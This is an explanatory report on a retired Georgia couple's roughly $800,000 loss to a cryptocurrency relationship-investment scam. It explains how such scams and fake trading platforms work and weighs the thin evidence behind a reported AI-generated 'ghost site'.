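# The $800,000 Georgia "ghost site" cryptocurrency scam and the evidence that AI was involved

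## How cryptocurrency investment scams work

In a cryptocurrency investment scam, criminals persuade someone to buy digital money and send it to an investment that does not exist. In the type this report covers, a stranger befriends the victim online, spends weeks or months earning trust, and then steers the victim to a fake trading platform, a website or app that displays invented balances and profits while the deposits go to the scammers. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). That was about a third of all losses people reported to the center that year, and more than for any other kind of fraud.

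Jerry and Mindy Dunaway, a retired couple in Gwinnett County, Georgia, lost about $802,000 to a cryptocurrency investment scam between March and June 2025. Police reportedly told them that an AI-generated "ghost site" had falsified the account Jerry was looking at. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of cryptocurrency and of how these scams usually work, with or without AI.

Reported losses are probably too low, since many victims never file a complaint. The Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *Beware of Relationship Investment Scams During Valentine's Week* (2026) puts the cost to Americans at an estimated $10 billion a year. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a computer science paper, cites an estimate of $75 billion in direct losses worldwide between 2020 and 2024, which researchers reached by tracing wallets linked to known scams. The $75 billion figure needs some caution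 because *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly the same total as the amount criminals laundered through scam-linked accounts, which is not quite the same as the amount victims lost.

### What to call it

The best-known name for these scams, "pig butchering", translates the Chinese *sha zhu pan*, a term that comes from the scammers themselves. Acharya and Holz (2024) explain in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* that the victim is the pig, which the scammer fattens before slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) asked people to stop using the phrase, arguing that it dehumanizes and shames victims, which deters them from going to the police. It proposed "romance baiting" instead, and Gressel and colleagues follow that usage.

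Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims for *Hello, is this Anna?*, and 69% found the term "pig butchering" offensive. INTERPOL's announcement gave no figures on whether the term keeps people from reporting the scams.

"Romance baiting" is also an imperfect term because many of these scams involve no romance. The scammer may pose as a friend, or as someone who is good with money. "Relationship investment scam" covers all of these. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, uses this term in *Dating or Defrauding?* (2025), a warning campaign it led, and IOSCO (2026), the international body of securities regulators, uses it too.

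### Cryptocurrency, wallets and exchanges

Cryptocurrency is money that generally exists only in electronic form and that no government backs or insures. With ordinary online payments, a bank or card company keeps the accounts and settles disputes. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Nakamoto, proposed replacing these companies with a network of computers that would keep one shared record of every payment. The paper led to the first widely used cryptocurrency.

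That record is the blockchain. The network adds payments to it in batches called blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo its block and every later one, and in Bitcoin each block takes a great deal of computing to produce. Nakamoto calculated that someone with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance of rewriting a payment that has one block on top of it, and less than a 0.1% chance once there are five. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with a traditional database, where an operator can change the data with a simple update. Anyone can also read and check the record on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's.

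People use cryptocurrency through a wallet. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a staff bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that a wallet stores keys rather than the coins themselves. The private key is a long random passcode that authorizes payments, like a password. Other people use the public key to send coins to the wallet, much as they would use an email address to send a message. Anyone who has the private key can spend the coins, and an owner who loses it permanently loses access to them.

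Most newcomers also need an exchange, a company that converts ordinary money into cryptocurrency and back. Customers can move their coins to their own wallet or leave them on the exchange. If they leave them, the exchange controls the private keys, and the customer has an account with the company. If the company goes bankrupt or is hacked, the customer may lose access to the coins.

A relationship investment scam typically involves two payments. First, the victim sends dollars from a bank to an exchange, which may be legitimate, and receives the cryptocurrency they paid for. Then the victim sends the cryptocurrency to an address that the scammers control. The theft happens in this second payment, which doesn't involve a bank, so the victim has no bank to call about it. *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that people who pay in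 cryptocurrency can usually get their money back only if the recipient returns it.

Nakamoto deliberately made Bitcoin payments impractical to reverse, arguing that this "would protect sellers from fraud". Banks cannot offer truly final payments, Nakamoto complained, because they cannot avoid mediating disputes. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, was supposed to protect buyers. The victim of a fake trading platform has no escrow, and the recipient of the payment is the one committing the fraud.

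### The balance on the screen

These scams depend on victims mistaking the balance shown on a website for a record of coins they hold. The displayed balance is only a claim by whoever runs the site, whereas the blockchain records which coins an address actually holds.

Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam-reporting service, describes platforms that use fake data to display trades and profits when no trading takes place. For example, someone might send $10,000 worth of bitcoin to a fake platform and see a balance of $14,000 on their account page a week later. The blockchain would show the $10,000 arriving at an address, and probably moving on to other addresses soon afterwards as the scammers launder it. It would not show the $4,000 profit, because the platform made it up.

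Victims may find the fraud hard to detect on a blockchain because it lists addresses, not names. A victim who looked up the transfer would see that the coins had reached the address the platform supplied, as they would in an honest deposit. Genuine exchanges also require much the same trust. They too show customers a figure from the company's own records, and according to the SEC bulletin, some custodians pool their customers' coins rather than hold them individually. Even the customer of an honest exchange may therefore be unable to identify their own coins on the blockchain. Unlike a scam platform, an honest exchange has the coins and will return them on request, but for most customers the only practical way to test this is to make a withdrawal.

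The FBI's experience suggests that the screen is very convincing. In Operation Level Up, which began in 2024, agents identify people who are paying into these scams and contact them. An FBI official said in TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* that three-quarters of those notified did not know they were being scammed, and called what such victims see "a dummy account". By April 2026 the bureau had notified almost 9,000 people, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026).

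### The stages of the scam

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages (hook, line and sinker) and Oak and Shafiq divide it into seven, but both describe much the same order of events.

The scam starts with an unsolicited message. This might be a text apparently meant for someone else, an approach on a dating app or social network, or an invitation to a chat group that shares investment tips. The scammers soon move the conversation to a private messaging app, although the Dunaways' conversation began on one, WhatsApp. Moving the conversation isolates the victim and avoids any safeguards the social network or dating site may have. In the first exchanges, the scammers also ask about the person's job, family, daily routine and investing experience to work out whether there is enough money to justify the effort. They drop people who seem unpromising.

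The scammer then spends a long time befriending the victim. They write often, remember details, share a made-up life story and appear to be doing well. This period lasted three to eleven months in Oak and Shafiq's interviews, but weeks in other accounts. The scammer gradually brings up money, mentions some profitable trades, credits them to special knowledge or an inside source, and offers to show the victim how it works.

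The first deposits are small. Oak and Shafiq's interviewees began with $20 to $125, which few people would worry much about, and the platform quickly displayed a profit.

At this point the scammers may let the victim withdraw some money. The CFTC describes them encouraging people to withdraw small amounts and spend the money on themselves. A cautious investor would test the platform by making a withdrawal, so a small payout makes it look legitimate. But the payout doesn't show that the rest of the displayed balance exists, because the scammers can choose to pay a small sum of real money.

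It is less clear how often scammers let victims make an early withdrawal. The CFTC, Gressel and colleagues, and Acharya and Holz all treat this as a normal part of the scheme, but only three of the 26 victims in Oak and Shafiq's study said the scammers had allowed it. Although the sample is too small to be conclusive, it suggests that many people invest heavily without ever getting any money back.

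Victims make ten payments on average, each larger than the last, according to research cited by the CFTC. The scammers invent opportunities that will soon close, and the platform may offer a "loan" to help the victim invest more. In the cases behind the 2026 arrests, US prosecutors allege that scammers also urged victims to take out real loans and borrow from friends and family. Borrowing is one way victims can lose more than they had to begin with.

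When the victim tries to withdraw a large amount, the platform reports a technical fault or a frozen account, or it first demands a payment that it calls a tax or a fee. Sixteen of the 26 people whom Oak and Shafiq interviewed received such a demand for payment, and four of them paid. A platform that really held $500,000 for a customer could deduct the fee from that balance. The scammers ask for new money because the balance doesn't exist, and they keep this payment too.

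After that, the platform goes offline or the friend stops answering. Some victims then hear from people who offer to get the stolen money back for a fee. These offers are usually recovery scams, which defraud the same victim a second time.

### Who runs the scams

Organized criminal groups based in Southeast Asia run most of these operations, according to the FBI. Many work from scam compounds, guarded sites where workers send messages all day under threat of punishment. A large share of the workers are themselves victims of human trafficking. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. They thought many more had escaped notice.

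The business also operates outside that region. In April 2026, an operation by the FBI and the Dubai and Chinese police dismantled at least nine scam centers and led to at least 276 arrests, all but one by Dubai authorities.

### Generative AI, language models and site builders

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, voices or computer code on request. One kind, the large language model (LLM), writes text and code and holds conversations. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing so it learns to continue a passage plausibly, then train it further to follow instructions and keep up a consistent persona. It can sound sympathetic without having feelings because it has learned the patterns of sympathetic language. An AI site builder turns a written description into a working website, so someone who cannot program can use it to create an online shop or a booking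 page.

A scammer could use an LLM to write or translate messages, an image generator to create photographs of the new friend, and a site builder to produce the trading platform's pages. But these scams don't require any of these tools. Relationship investment scams first appeared in China in early 2016, according to *Victim as a Service*, more than six years before ChatGPT made LLMs familiar to the public. At that time, people wrote the messages and programmers built the websites. A persuasive friend and a professional-looking platform are therefore not, on their own, evidence that a scammer used AI.

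## What happened to the Dunaways

The fullest account is The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Gwinnett couple warn others after losing $800K in cryptocurrency scam* (2025), which draws on an interview with Jerry Dunaway and on the police report. Atlanta television stations also interviewed the couple in June 2025, and their sons told the story in an online fundraiser. Almost everything in these accounts comes from the family or the Gwinnett County police. The written versions include no chat messages, payment records or pictures of the trading screens.

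### The message from "Sophei Van Buren"

Jerry was 74 at the time and Mindy was 73. They had moved to the Atlanta area from Ohio about 30 years earlier. He is a Navy veteran who worked in sales for most of his life, and she is a pen-and-ink illustrator. Jerry had some experience buying stocks, but he told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that essentially all he knew about scams came from his phone labeling callers as likely fraudsters.

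In March 2025 Jerry received a WhatsApp message from someone using the name "Sophei Van Buren". They chatted about nothing in particular, then about investments. "And it's like, 'Oh, have you thought about crypto?'" he told WSB-TV (2025). He compared cryptocurrency to Amazon and Google in their early days, when investors did very well. Van Buren joked with him and at one point flirted, according to the family and the police report. Jerry preferred not to describe her other tactics.

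It is not clear who was writing to Jerry. The newspaper calls Van Buren a woman, but in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia couple loses $800K in sophisticated cryptocurrency scam*, Jerry refers to the person who got him trading as "he". The sons' appeal, GoFundMe's *$802K Crypto Scam Loss* (2025), describes a scammer who "appeared like a legitimate investors group". Several people may have taken part, or Jerry may have stopped thinking of Van Buren as a real woman by the time he spoke to reporters.

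### The borrowed name

According to the police report, Van Buren gave Jerry a LinkedIn account and a company website to "show that she was real and serious about the trading opportunity". Anyone can open a LinkedIn account or register a website under an invented name, so neither proved much.

Jerry told police that he also looked further into Van Buren and found something about funding and advice for startups that involved a company called Alliance of Angels. This is a real investment group in Seattle, and nothing suggests that it had any part in the scam. According to GeekWire, it dates from 1998 and has more than 180 members, who each decide which young technology companies to back. Together they have invested more than $125 million in over 250 startups.

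The police report, as quoted in the press, doesn't explain how the group's name came up. But the phrase Jerry remembered closely matches the slogan on the group's home page, where Alliance of Angels offered "funding and advice for startups in the Pacific Northwest". The scammers may have copied the slogan into Van Buren's profile or website. Or, without forging anything, they may have claimed a connection with the group and left Jerry to find its genuine site.

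In either case, his search showed that Alliance of Angels was a real organization with a long record, but not that Van Buren had anything to do with it. Angel investors buy stakes in new companies. Teaching a retiree in Georgia to trade cryptocurrency isn't part of that business, though someone unfamiliar with startup investing could easily miss the mismatch.

The scammers also gave Jerry the name of someone the newspaper called "the company's former CEO" to make him feel more at ease. It is unclear whether "the company" meant Van Buren's supposed company or Alliance of Angels. If the name belonged to a real executive, it would have held up in a search, as the group's name did. This kind of impersonation seems to be getting more common. In the SEC's *Beware of Fraudsters Impersonating Investment Professionals and Firms*, the FBI and the SEC warn of a significant rise in complaints about it.

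### Gains on the screen

Van Buren helped Jerry with small transactions at first. Jerry heard that a team of analysts would tell him the best time to trade. Such a team would explain how a beginner could make so much money, and it would give him a reason to trade when told to. None of the accounts of the scam names an analyst or describes Jerry talking to one.

"I was seeing 50% gains, and one time I withdrew $20,000," he told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. He didn't say whether the 50% was profit on particular trades or on everything he had put in. The $20,000 was apparently real money, since he told FOX 5 Atlanta that he could take funds out and use them himself.

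This payout probably did a lot to convince him, because he had tested the platform with a substantial withdrawal and received the money. Few of the victims in Oak and Shafiq's study reported this. The scammers could afford the payout, as $20,000 is about 2.5% of what the family says it lost. None of the accounts dates the withdrawal or gives the total he had deposited by then, so we can't tell whether he had ever withdrawn more than he had put in.

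He then invested more. His sons wrote that their parents eventually "bet the farm", putting in their life savings, their stocks and borrowed money. The sons didn't say how much their parents had borrowed or from whom. The couple would ordinarily still owe the borrowed money.

### The withdrawal that failed

In early June Jerry tried to transfer a sizable amount to his personal bank account. The cryptocurrency account still displayed a balance, but he couldn't withdraw any of it. He called 911.

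WSB-TV reported that the couple lost the money over several months, as is usual in these scams. The sons say it was gone "in an instant" on June 6, 2025, which is probably the day the family discovered the loss. That date fits the newspaper's statement on June 12 that this had happened "last week". The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms involving AI, uses June 12 because the first public report appeared that day.

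Jerry and his sons give different accounts of how the fraud came to light. Jerry's centers on the failed withdrawal and the call to police. His sons wrote on GoFundMe that the fraud became obvious when family members "dug deeper", by which time it was too late. Both accounts could be true, but it is unclear whether the relatives stepped in before or after the 911 call.

None of the accounts mentions a demand for a tax or fee, which scammers often make at this point. Jerry may have called the police before the scammers could make one, or it may not have come up in the interviews.

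### How much they lost

Jerry and his sons put the loss at $802,000, and WSB-TV attributed the same figure to the police report. FOX 5 Atlanta wrote "nearly $800,000" in one place and "roughly $800,000" in another. "Nearly" implies a total below $800,000, but this is most likely loose rounding, as there is no sign that the station had a separate estimate.

The $802,000 figure is uncertain too. The number in the police report probably came from Jerry, since a police spokesman said the department was still investigating the amount. The couple were still working out the total themselves when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution interviewed them. They had been consulting an accountant, and boxes of receipts littered their home.

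It is also unclear what the figure counts, and none of the outlets explained how it was calculated. It may be everything the couple paid in, in which case the $20,000 Jerry withdrew would reduce the net loss to $782,000. Or it may be the last balance he saw on the screen, which would include profits the scammers had made up. With a 50% gain, for example, a displayed balance of $802,000 would mean the couple had deposited only about $535,000. The sons' appeal fits the first reading better, because they describe the loss as savings, stocks and loans that their parents had put in.

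### What the police said

Cpl. Juan Madiedo, a Gwinnett police spokesman and the only police official named in the coverage, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Jerry "did send money to someone" and that officers were still looking into how much he had sent and why. The statement confirms a payment but does not call it a fraud or mention cryptocurrency or AI. Police spokespeople tend to be guarded in the first days of a case, so this is not a reason to think that the department doubted Jerry.

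Much of the police report is Jerry's story as an officer wrote it down. The passage about Alliance of Angels, for example, begins "Dunaway stated that". The officer listed Sophei Van Buren as the suspect, although it was unclear whether this was anyone's real name. The report also listed three offenses: theft by deception; deceptive, fraudulent or abusive telemarketing; and an offense that covers the exploitation of disabled or elderly people. It classed the last two as felonies. Madiedo said these charges were essentially placeholders and the actual ones could vary. Police had arrested nobody when the article came out on June 12.

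Jerry said police officers told him that the money was probably out of the country and that the FBI would have to get involved. The family filed a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the bureau opened an investigation. Jerry also said the officers told him there was "always a chance" of getting the money back, but investigators told FOX 5 that victims in cases like this rarely do.

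### Four descriptions of the deception

The accounts differ most over what was on Jerry's phone, and AI's part in the case depends heavily on that. He also spoke to the Atlanta television station 11Alive. Moneywise's *This Atlanta couple says they lost $800K to a sophisticated crypto scam* quotes that interview. A sister version of the article, Money.ca's *This couple says they lost $800K to a sophisticated crypto scam*, dates the station's report to June 12, 2025.

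| Account | Description of the deception | Who it came from |
|---|---|---|
| FOX 5 Atlanta | The app was real, but scammers had created an AI-generated "ghost site" that manipulated what Jerry saw | Police, with no officer named |
| WSB-TV | Scammers used fake platforms and sophisticated malware that mimicked real transactions | What police "believe", with no officer named |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Scammers placed fake screens and buttons on his accounts, which also linked money to other places | Jerry |
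| Moneywise, quoting 11Alive | "You swear to God you're talking to a real person" | Jerry |

The first two descriptions both come from the Gwinnett police but are hard to reconcile. They differ on whether the app was real or the platforms were fake, and on whether the cause was a website, which can deceive people without installing anything on their phones, or malware, harmful software that runs on the victim's device. Some combination is possible, such as a genuine app that displayed a fraudulent web page. But the differences between the two stations' accounts suggest that the police had no settled technical explanation, or that one station garbled it.

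In all three descriptions, the screen misled Jerry about his money. Only FOX 5 reported that AI had generated any part of the screen.

That claim may have passed through several people before it reached the public. The station's note on its sources lists only reporter Denise Dillon's conversation with Jerry and Mindy Dunaway. An officer may have explained the "ghost site" to Jerry, and Dillon may have summarized what Jerry told her. The station may also have talked to the police directly, since it attributes a general comment about recovering money to investigators. But it quotes no officer about the claim and doesn't indicate who chose the words "AI-generated".

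Jerry doesn't mention AI in his only direct quotation about what the police found. "He was able to identify that what I was seeing on CryptoWallet wasn't there," he told FOX 5 Atlanta, apparently referring to an officer. (It is unclear whether CryptoWallet was the app's name or just what Jerry called it.) An officer could conclude this by finding that the money on the screen didn't exist. Showing that AI had produced the page would take further evidence, perhaps from the site's code or the people who built it. None of the accounts describes such evidence or reports that police examined the site or the phone.

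The 11Alive remark could be about AI in a different part of the scam. Jerry's full remark was, "You swear to God you're talking to a real person. It's that sophisticated now." He may have meant that he had been chatting with a machine, or equally that Van Buren was a very convincing fake, whether a person or a machine was typing. Moneywise doesn't quote the question he was answering, which might have shown which he meant. The article also cites Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, who said that scammers use AI to talk with many potential investors at once, but he was describing scams in general and offered no evidence about this one.

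The sons also mentioned AI in their appeal, writing that "social media and AI can bend reality". This too is a general observation. It shows that the family had AI in mind when they tried to make sense of what had happened, which could have influenced how they relayed what the police told them. It is just as possible that the police gave them the idea.

All the outlets relied on the same couple and the same police department, so the evidence is narrower than the number of outlets makes it look. Some of the quotations also overlap. WSB-TV reported that Jerry told the station, "This is a no-brainer. You invest more," while Moneywise reported that he said it to 11Alive. He may have spoken to both at once or repeated himself. FOX 5's is the only original report of the AI-generated site.

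Later retellings have made the claim sound firmer. Hoodline's *Georgia Couple Loses Life Savings of $800K to Sophisticated Cryptocurrency Scam* (January 2026), which the site labels "AI Assisted", describes "an AI-crafted 'ghost site'" without mentioning that the description came from police. Hoodline calls the trading app "deceptive", whereas FOX 5 had called it real. It also credits details to Cobb County's government news service, although the Dunaways live in Gwinnett County. The article adds no new facts about the case, but a reader who came across it first could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

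The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1681* (2026) is more careful, using "reportedly" and "purported" for the AI claim. It notes that the technical descriptions vary between outlets and that nobody has identified the AI tool or its developer.

### After the loss

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an arrest, recovered money, or a further police statement in the case. Georgia's attorney general returned stolen cryptocurrency to other fraud victims in Cobb and Oconee counties in August 2026, according to the Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr Returns Stolen Crypto to Investment Fraud Victim in Cobb County* (2026).

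Gwinnett police receive around 100 internet scam complaints every week, and only about 2% lead to arrests, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *She thought it was Chase Bank calling then her money vanished* (2025). The lack of an arrest is therefore not surprising, and it is little indication of how strong the evidence was or whether the scammers used AI.

Jerry told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that explaining the scam to his wife and family was probably the hardest part, and that he wanted to hide his head under a rock. He went public anyway because he thought people needed to know about these scams. "I'm willing to take the embarrassment to get the word out," he told WSB-TV. He also wanted people to work together to protect individuals better. Mindy warned that scammers will "use any tactic to pull you in".

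The couple described the money they had left as a "drop in the bucket". Their sons set a $200,000 goal on GoFundMe, about a quarter of the reported loss, to make their parents financially stable. The sons promised to give anything above that to a nonprofit that helps other victims of cryptocurrency scams. The page shows $5,000 raised from 34 donors.

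## How a fake trading platform shows money that is not there

The written accounts include no picture of Jerry's screen, but US investigators have described in detail how a similar platform displayed money that didn't exist.

### The case of tickmilleas.com

On December 2, 2025, the Justice Department (2025) announced the seizure of tickmilleas.com, a website that posed as an investment platform. It tied the site to Tai Chang, a scam compound in Myanmar (Burma). The evidence comes from the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2025), an agent's sworn statement to a judge. An affidavit like this only has to establish probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and redactions in the public version hide much of the evidence linking the site to the compound. The description of the site is better supported, because agents visited it and took screenshots.

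The site imitated TickMill, a genuine broker, according to The Record's *DOJ takes down Myanmar scam center website spoofing TickMill trading platform*. The site had a similar logo and claimed to hold a US license. Its login button took even visitors who had never registered to a page of currency and commodity prices, though a real broker would be unlikely to let people log in without an account.

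Two victims told the FBI how the scammers had coached them. One met "Luca" on a dating platform in about July 2025 and moved to WhatsApp at his request. Luca told the victim which apps to download and demonstrated trades on tickmilleas.com. The victim made a first deposit and was able to withdraw it. Luca then said a larger deposit would earn a higher percentage, and offered to put some of his own money into the victim's account to help reach it. When the FBI called, the victim still thought the investment was real and had sent about $30,000 two days earlier. The other victim met "Matteo" on Tinder, withdrew an initial $1,000 without trouble, then deposited about $70,000 and couldn't get it back.

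Victims also said the site displayed deposits that the scammers had supposedly made into their accounts. The site could display a contribution like Luca's even if he had put in no money.

The victims' deposits were real. Eight people sent about $126,000 in cryptocurrency to two of the addresses the site supplied. The scammers often moved a payment to another wallet within minutes and pooled it with other victims' money. The addresses held nothing that agents could seize.

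The site also advertised a mobile version, "Tickmill ST5 Mobile". Its App Store link brought up four apps with unrelated names: BTNEmax, BXLIZLDT-PRO, ReviseMate and TEADOBDA. The FBI thinks the mismatch was deliberate. If Apple removes an app, the website stays up and can link to another app, and a victim who reports the app may not realize that the website is part of the fraud.

According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2026), which concerns a later site, Apple confirmed that it had removed three apps by November 19 and four by December 2, and Google removed four in mid-December. The names of the removed apps are blacked out in both affidavits. Meta also took down more than 2,000 accounts after the FBI gave it information about the compound.

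In late March 2026 someone registered a replacement site with almost the same graphics, wording and price page as tickmilleas.com, this time under the name of another real broker. The FBI asked a judge for permission to seize it too. A later operation seized 503 scam websites, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*.

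### Where the numbers come from

When a customer opens an account page on a trading website, the site looks up the balance in a database and displays it. At an honest exchange, the balance changes because of real events such as deposits and trades, and an auditor can compare the database with the coins the company holds. On a fake platform, the scammers control the database and can type in any balance or profit, even if no trade took place and the company holds no coins. Jerry described the result to WSB-TV: "They show that you have money in, that you've made money."

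The market prices on such a site may be real. *Scaling the Fraud Economy* (Le Touz and Wójcik, 2026), a study for the security company Infoblox, found scam platforms that display live market data. A victim who checked the platform's bitcoin price against another source could find that the two matched, even though the platform had bought no bitcoin for the victim. Scammers can also make up the price to show a bigger gain than the market offers.

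Le Touz and Wójcik also bought access to the control panel of a ready-made scam platform. A group arrested by US authorities in February 2025 over frauds of more than $13 million had used the same software. The panel lists each victim's account number and current balance, and other screens show how profitable each worker is. When a victim deposits more than a set amount, the software alerts the administrator and moves the money out of junior workers' reach, probably so that they can't steal it. The operators therefore need accurate records of the real money, whatever they show victims. The security company CloudSEK similarly found a platform that blocked withdrawals for a supposed "tax review" while its management system kept tracking deposits.

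A fake platform can also display a loan that was never made. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions' *Alleged Cryptocurrency Trading Platform WEB3 Appears to Be Engaged in Fraud* (2025) relays an unverified complaint from an investor who reported losing $488,100 on the platform. "Cathy Roos", whom he had met on Telegram, supposedly lent him another $109,000, which appeared in his account as investment funds. When he tried to withdraw, WEB3 demanded "guarantee fees" and "transit fees". He made several payments, and when he refused to make more, the platform blocked his account. If his complaint is accurate, Roos may have lent him nothing, but the supposed loan made his balance look larger and may have made him feel indebted to her.

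### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They roughly match the scale of the Dunaways' loss but don't reconstruct Jerry's account. In this example, a victim makes three deposits, the platform displays a 50% gain after each, and the victim withdraws $20,000 after the second gain.

| Step | Balance on the screen | Victim's money the scammers have |
|---|---|---|
| Victim deposits $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
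| Platform displays a 50% gain | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Victim deposits $90,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| Platform displays a 50% gain | $157,500 | $100,000 |
| Victim withdraws $20,000 | $137,500 | $80,000 |
| Victim deposits $700,000 | $837,500 | $780,000 |
| Platform displays a 50% gain | $1,256,250 | $780,000 |

The victim has paid in $800,000, and the screen shows a balance of $1,256,250. The account is worth nothing, because the scammers have $780,000 of the victim's money and don't intend to return it, and the other $476,250 on the screen never existed.

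The payout cost the scammers 2.5% of the total deposits. It was a bigger risk when they made it, because the victim had deposited only $100,000 and could have stopped there.

The scammers spent nothing to display these gains and could have shown a final balance of $2 million just as easily. A larger balance also lets them demand more at the end. If they asked for a 10% "tax" before releasing the $1,256,250, the victim would have to pay another $125,625 in real money.

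### What the "ghost site" could have been

Police reportedly said that Jerry's app was real but that a "ghost site" manipulated what he saw. At least four arrangements could fit that description.

The app may have been a genuine wallet that opened the scammers' web page, since some wallet apps include a browser for cryptocurrency websites. The FBI says scammers increasingly offer their platforms through these browsers, and that victims commonly mistake the wallet app for the place where their investments are. This explanation closely matches FOX 5 Atlanta's description and would also fit the name "CryptoWallet", which Jerry used for whatever he was looking at.

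A genuine wallet could also explain why, as Jerry told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the account appeared to hold money but had zero funds available to transfer. The scammers' page could have displayed the false balance while the wallet, which takes its figures from the blockchain, correctly displayed zero. But a fake platform alone could also have shown both figures by displaying a large balance and labeling all of it unavailable.

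Scammers can also use a web page to take coins directly from a genuine wallet. Gallagher's study for the security company Sophos, *Latest evolution of ‘pig butchering’ scam lures victim into fake mining scheme*, reported growth in fraudulent sites that connect to people's wallets. The owner thinks they are only connecting the wallet, but they are also approving a transaction that lets the scammers take the coins. *Inside a Crypto Scam Nexus* (2025), an investigation by DomainTools, a company that tracks website registrations, found an unfinished site that seemed designed for this.

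If this happened to Jerry, his coins could have stayed in his wallet until early June, which would fit his sons' statement that the money was gone "in an instant". Blockchain records could settle the question by showing either a series of payments from March onward or a large removal at the end.

Alternatively, Jerry may have used a genuine trading program connected to the scammers' server. MetaTrader, for example, is a well-known trading app in which customers choose a broker. Le Touz and Wójcik report that suppliers of scam platforms register as brokers with such programs and lease the access to scammers. The victim installs the real app and selects the fake broker, which then controls the account. Sophos has described a ring based in Hong Kong that used MetaTrader 4 to run a fake gold market.

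This would explain why police called the app real, and it fits FOX 5's description of a mobile trading app. But this method wouldn't require a "site". It also fits poorly with Jerry's statement that the scammers had placed "fake screens and buttons" on his accounts, because MetaTrader's screens and buttons would be real and only the account figures would be false. The names of the app and the broker selected in it would show whether this happened.

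A counterfeit app would contradict FOX 5's report, unless "real" meant only that the app came from an official store. An officer could reasonably have meant that. The tickmilleas.com apps were in Apple's store, and CloudSEK found a fraudulent trading app that had passed Apple's review. Le Touz and Wójcik describe an app that looked like a news app but contained a hidden trading panel.

Many counterfeit apps do little more than open a website. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thousands of fake investment platforms in 2024 that appeared to come from a single toolkit. The Android apps it reviewed only displayed the platforms' websites. Novacrypt, an iPhone "app" that DomainTools investigated, was just a home-screen icon that opened a fraudulent login page in the phone's browser.

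A counterfeit app fits both the "fake screens and buttons" and WSB-TV's reference to "fake platforms". Police could test this by asking the company named in the app whether it had published the app. FBI agents did much the same with tickmilleas.com when they emailed the genuine broker, which replied that it had no connection with the site.

The remaining possibility, which only WSB-TV mentions, is that malware altered Jerry's screen. Infoblox's *Scams, Slaves and (Malware-as-a) Service* (2026) traced a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, to scam centers in Cambodia. DomainTools also found a fake trading site with code that tried to contact an internet address used by an Android trojan, but didn't show that the site had infected anyone.

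But scammers who run the platform have little need for malware, because they already control the numbers on it. They would need malware to make a false balance appear inside a genuine account, such as one at an honest exchange. Police could test for malware by opening the same account on a different device. If the false balance appeared there too, it was coming from the server and not from Jerry's phone. Police could also have a forensic examiner search the phone for malware.

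A genuine wallet fits the published accounts best, because it explains both the "real" app and the zero available to transfer. A counterfeit from an official store is also plausible, and the evidence for malware is weakest. Knowing the app's full name and developer would probably narrow the possibilities a great deal, but none of the news reports gives them. In all four cases, the false balance would look the same to the victim whether a person or an AI had written the software.

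### Checks on a suspicious platform

Anyone can look up a cryptocurrency address on a blockchain explorer, a website that displays the public record. This check works best when the coins are supposed to be in the customer's own wallet. If the explorer shows that the coins have left that wallet, a balance that still includes them is false.

The check is less useful when the platform claims to hold the coins itself, because honest exchanges may also pool their customers' coins. A deposit that leaves within minutes, as many did at tickmilleas.com, is suspicious but doesn't prove fraud.

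An FBI accountant used the same record to trace payments backward from the tickmilleas.com addresses to US exchanges. The FBI then used legal process to get information from the exchanges and identified 21 potential victims. It had interviewed nine of them by the time of the first affidavit. All nine described this kind of scam, and seven named tickmilleas.com.

Most people will find regulators' registers easier to use. The tickmilleas.com home page gave a membership number for the National Futures Association, the self-regulatory body for the US futures industry. Agents searched the association's public database and found no record of it. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions' *Alleged Cryptocurrency Platforms MMOCoin and ROYCoin, Appear to be Engaged in Fraud* (2025) recommends BrokerCheck, a free database of investment professionals, and advises people outside Washington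 to contact their own state's securities regulator.

A missing registration is a strong warning, but finding a registration doesn't prove the platform is legitimate. Scammers can copy a licensed firm's details. The replacement for tickmilleas.com used a real broker's logo and street address, with a phone number and email address that were similar to the broker's but not the same. The Washington regulator therefore advises people to contact the firm through the details in the register, not the ones the stranger provides. Even this may not expose a shell company that the scammers have registered themselves. According to Le Touz and Wójcik, some suppliers of scam platforms include registration with a local financial regulator in their packages.

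Other signs of legitimacy are also easy to obtain. The supposed operators of MMOCoin and ROYCoin each had a token listed on CoinMarketCap, a popular price-tracking site, but the figures appeared to be self-reported. The regulator found more than 20 other suspicious sites using the same template as the two platforms, including one named Novacrypt. CloudSEK describes scammers who paid for press releases on financial websites so that people searching for the platform would find favorable coverage. Searching for a company's name, as Jerry did, can turn up material that the scammers planted.

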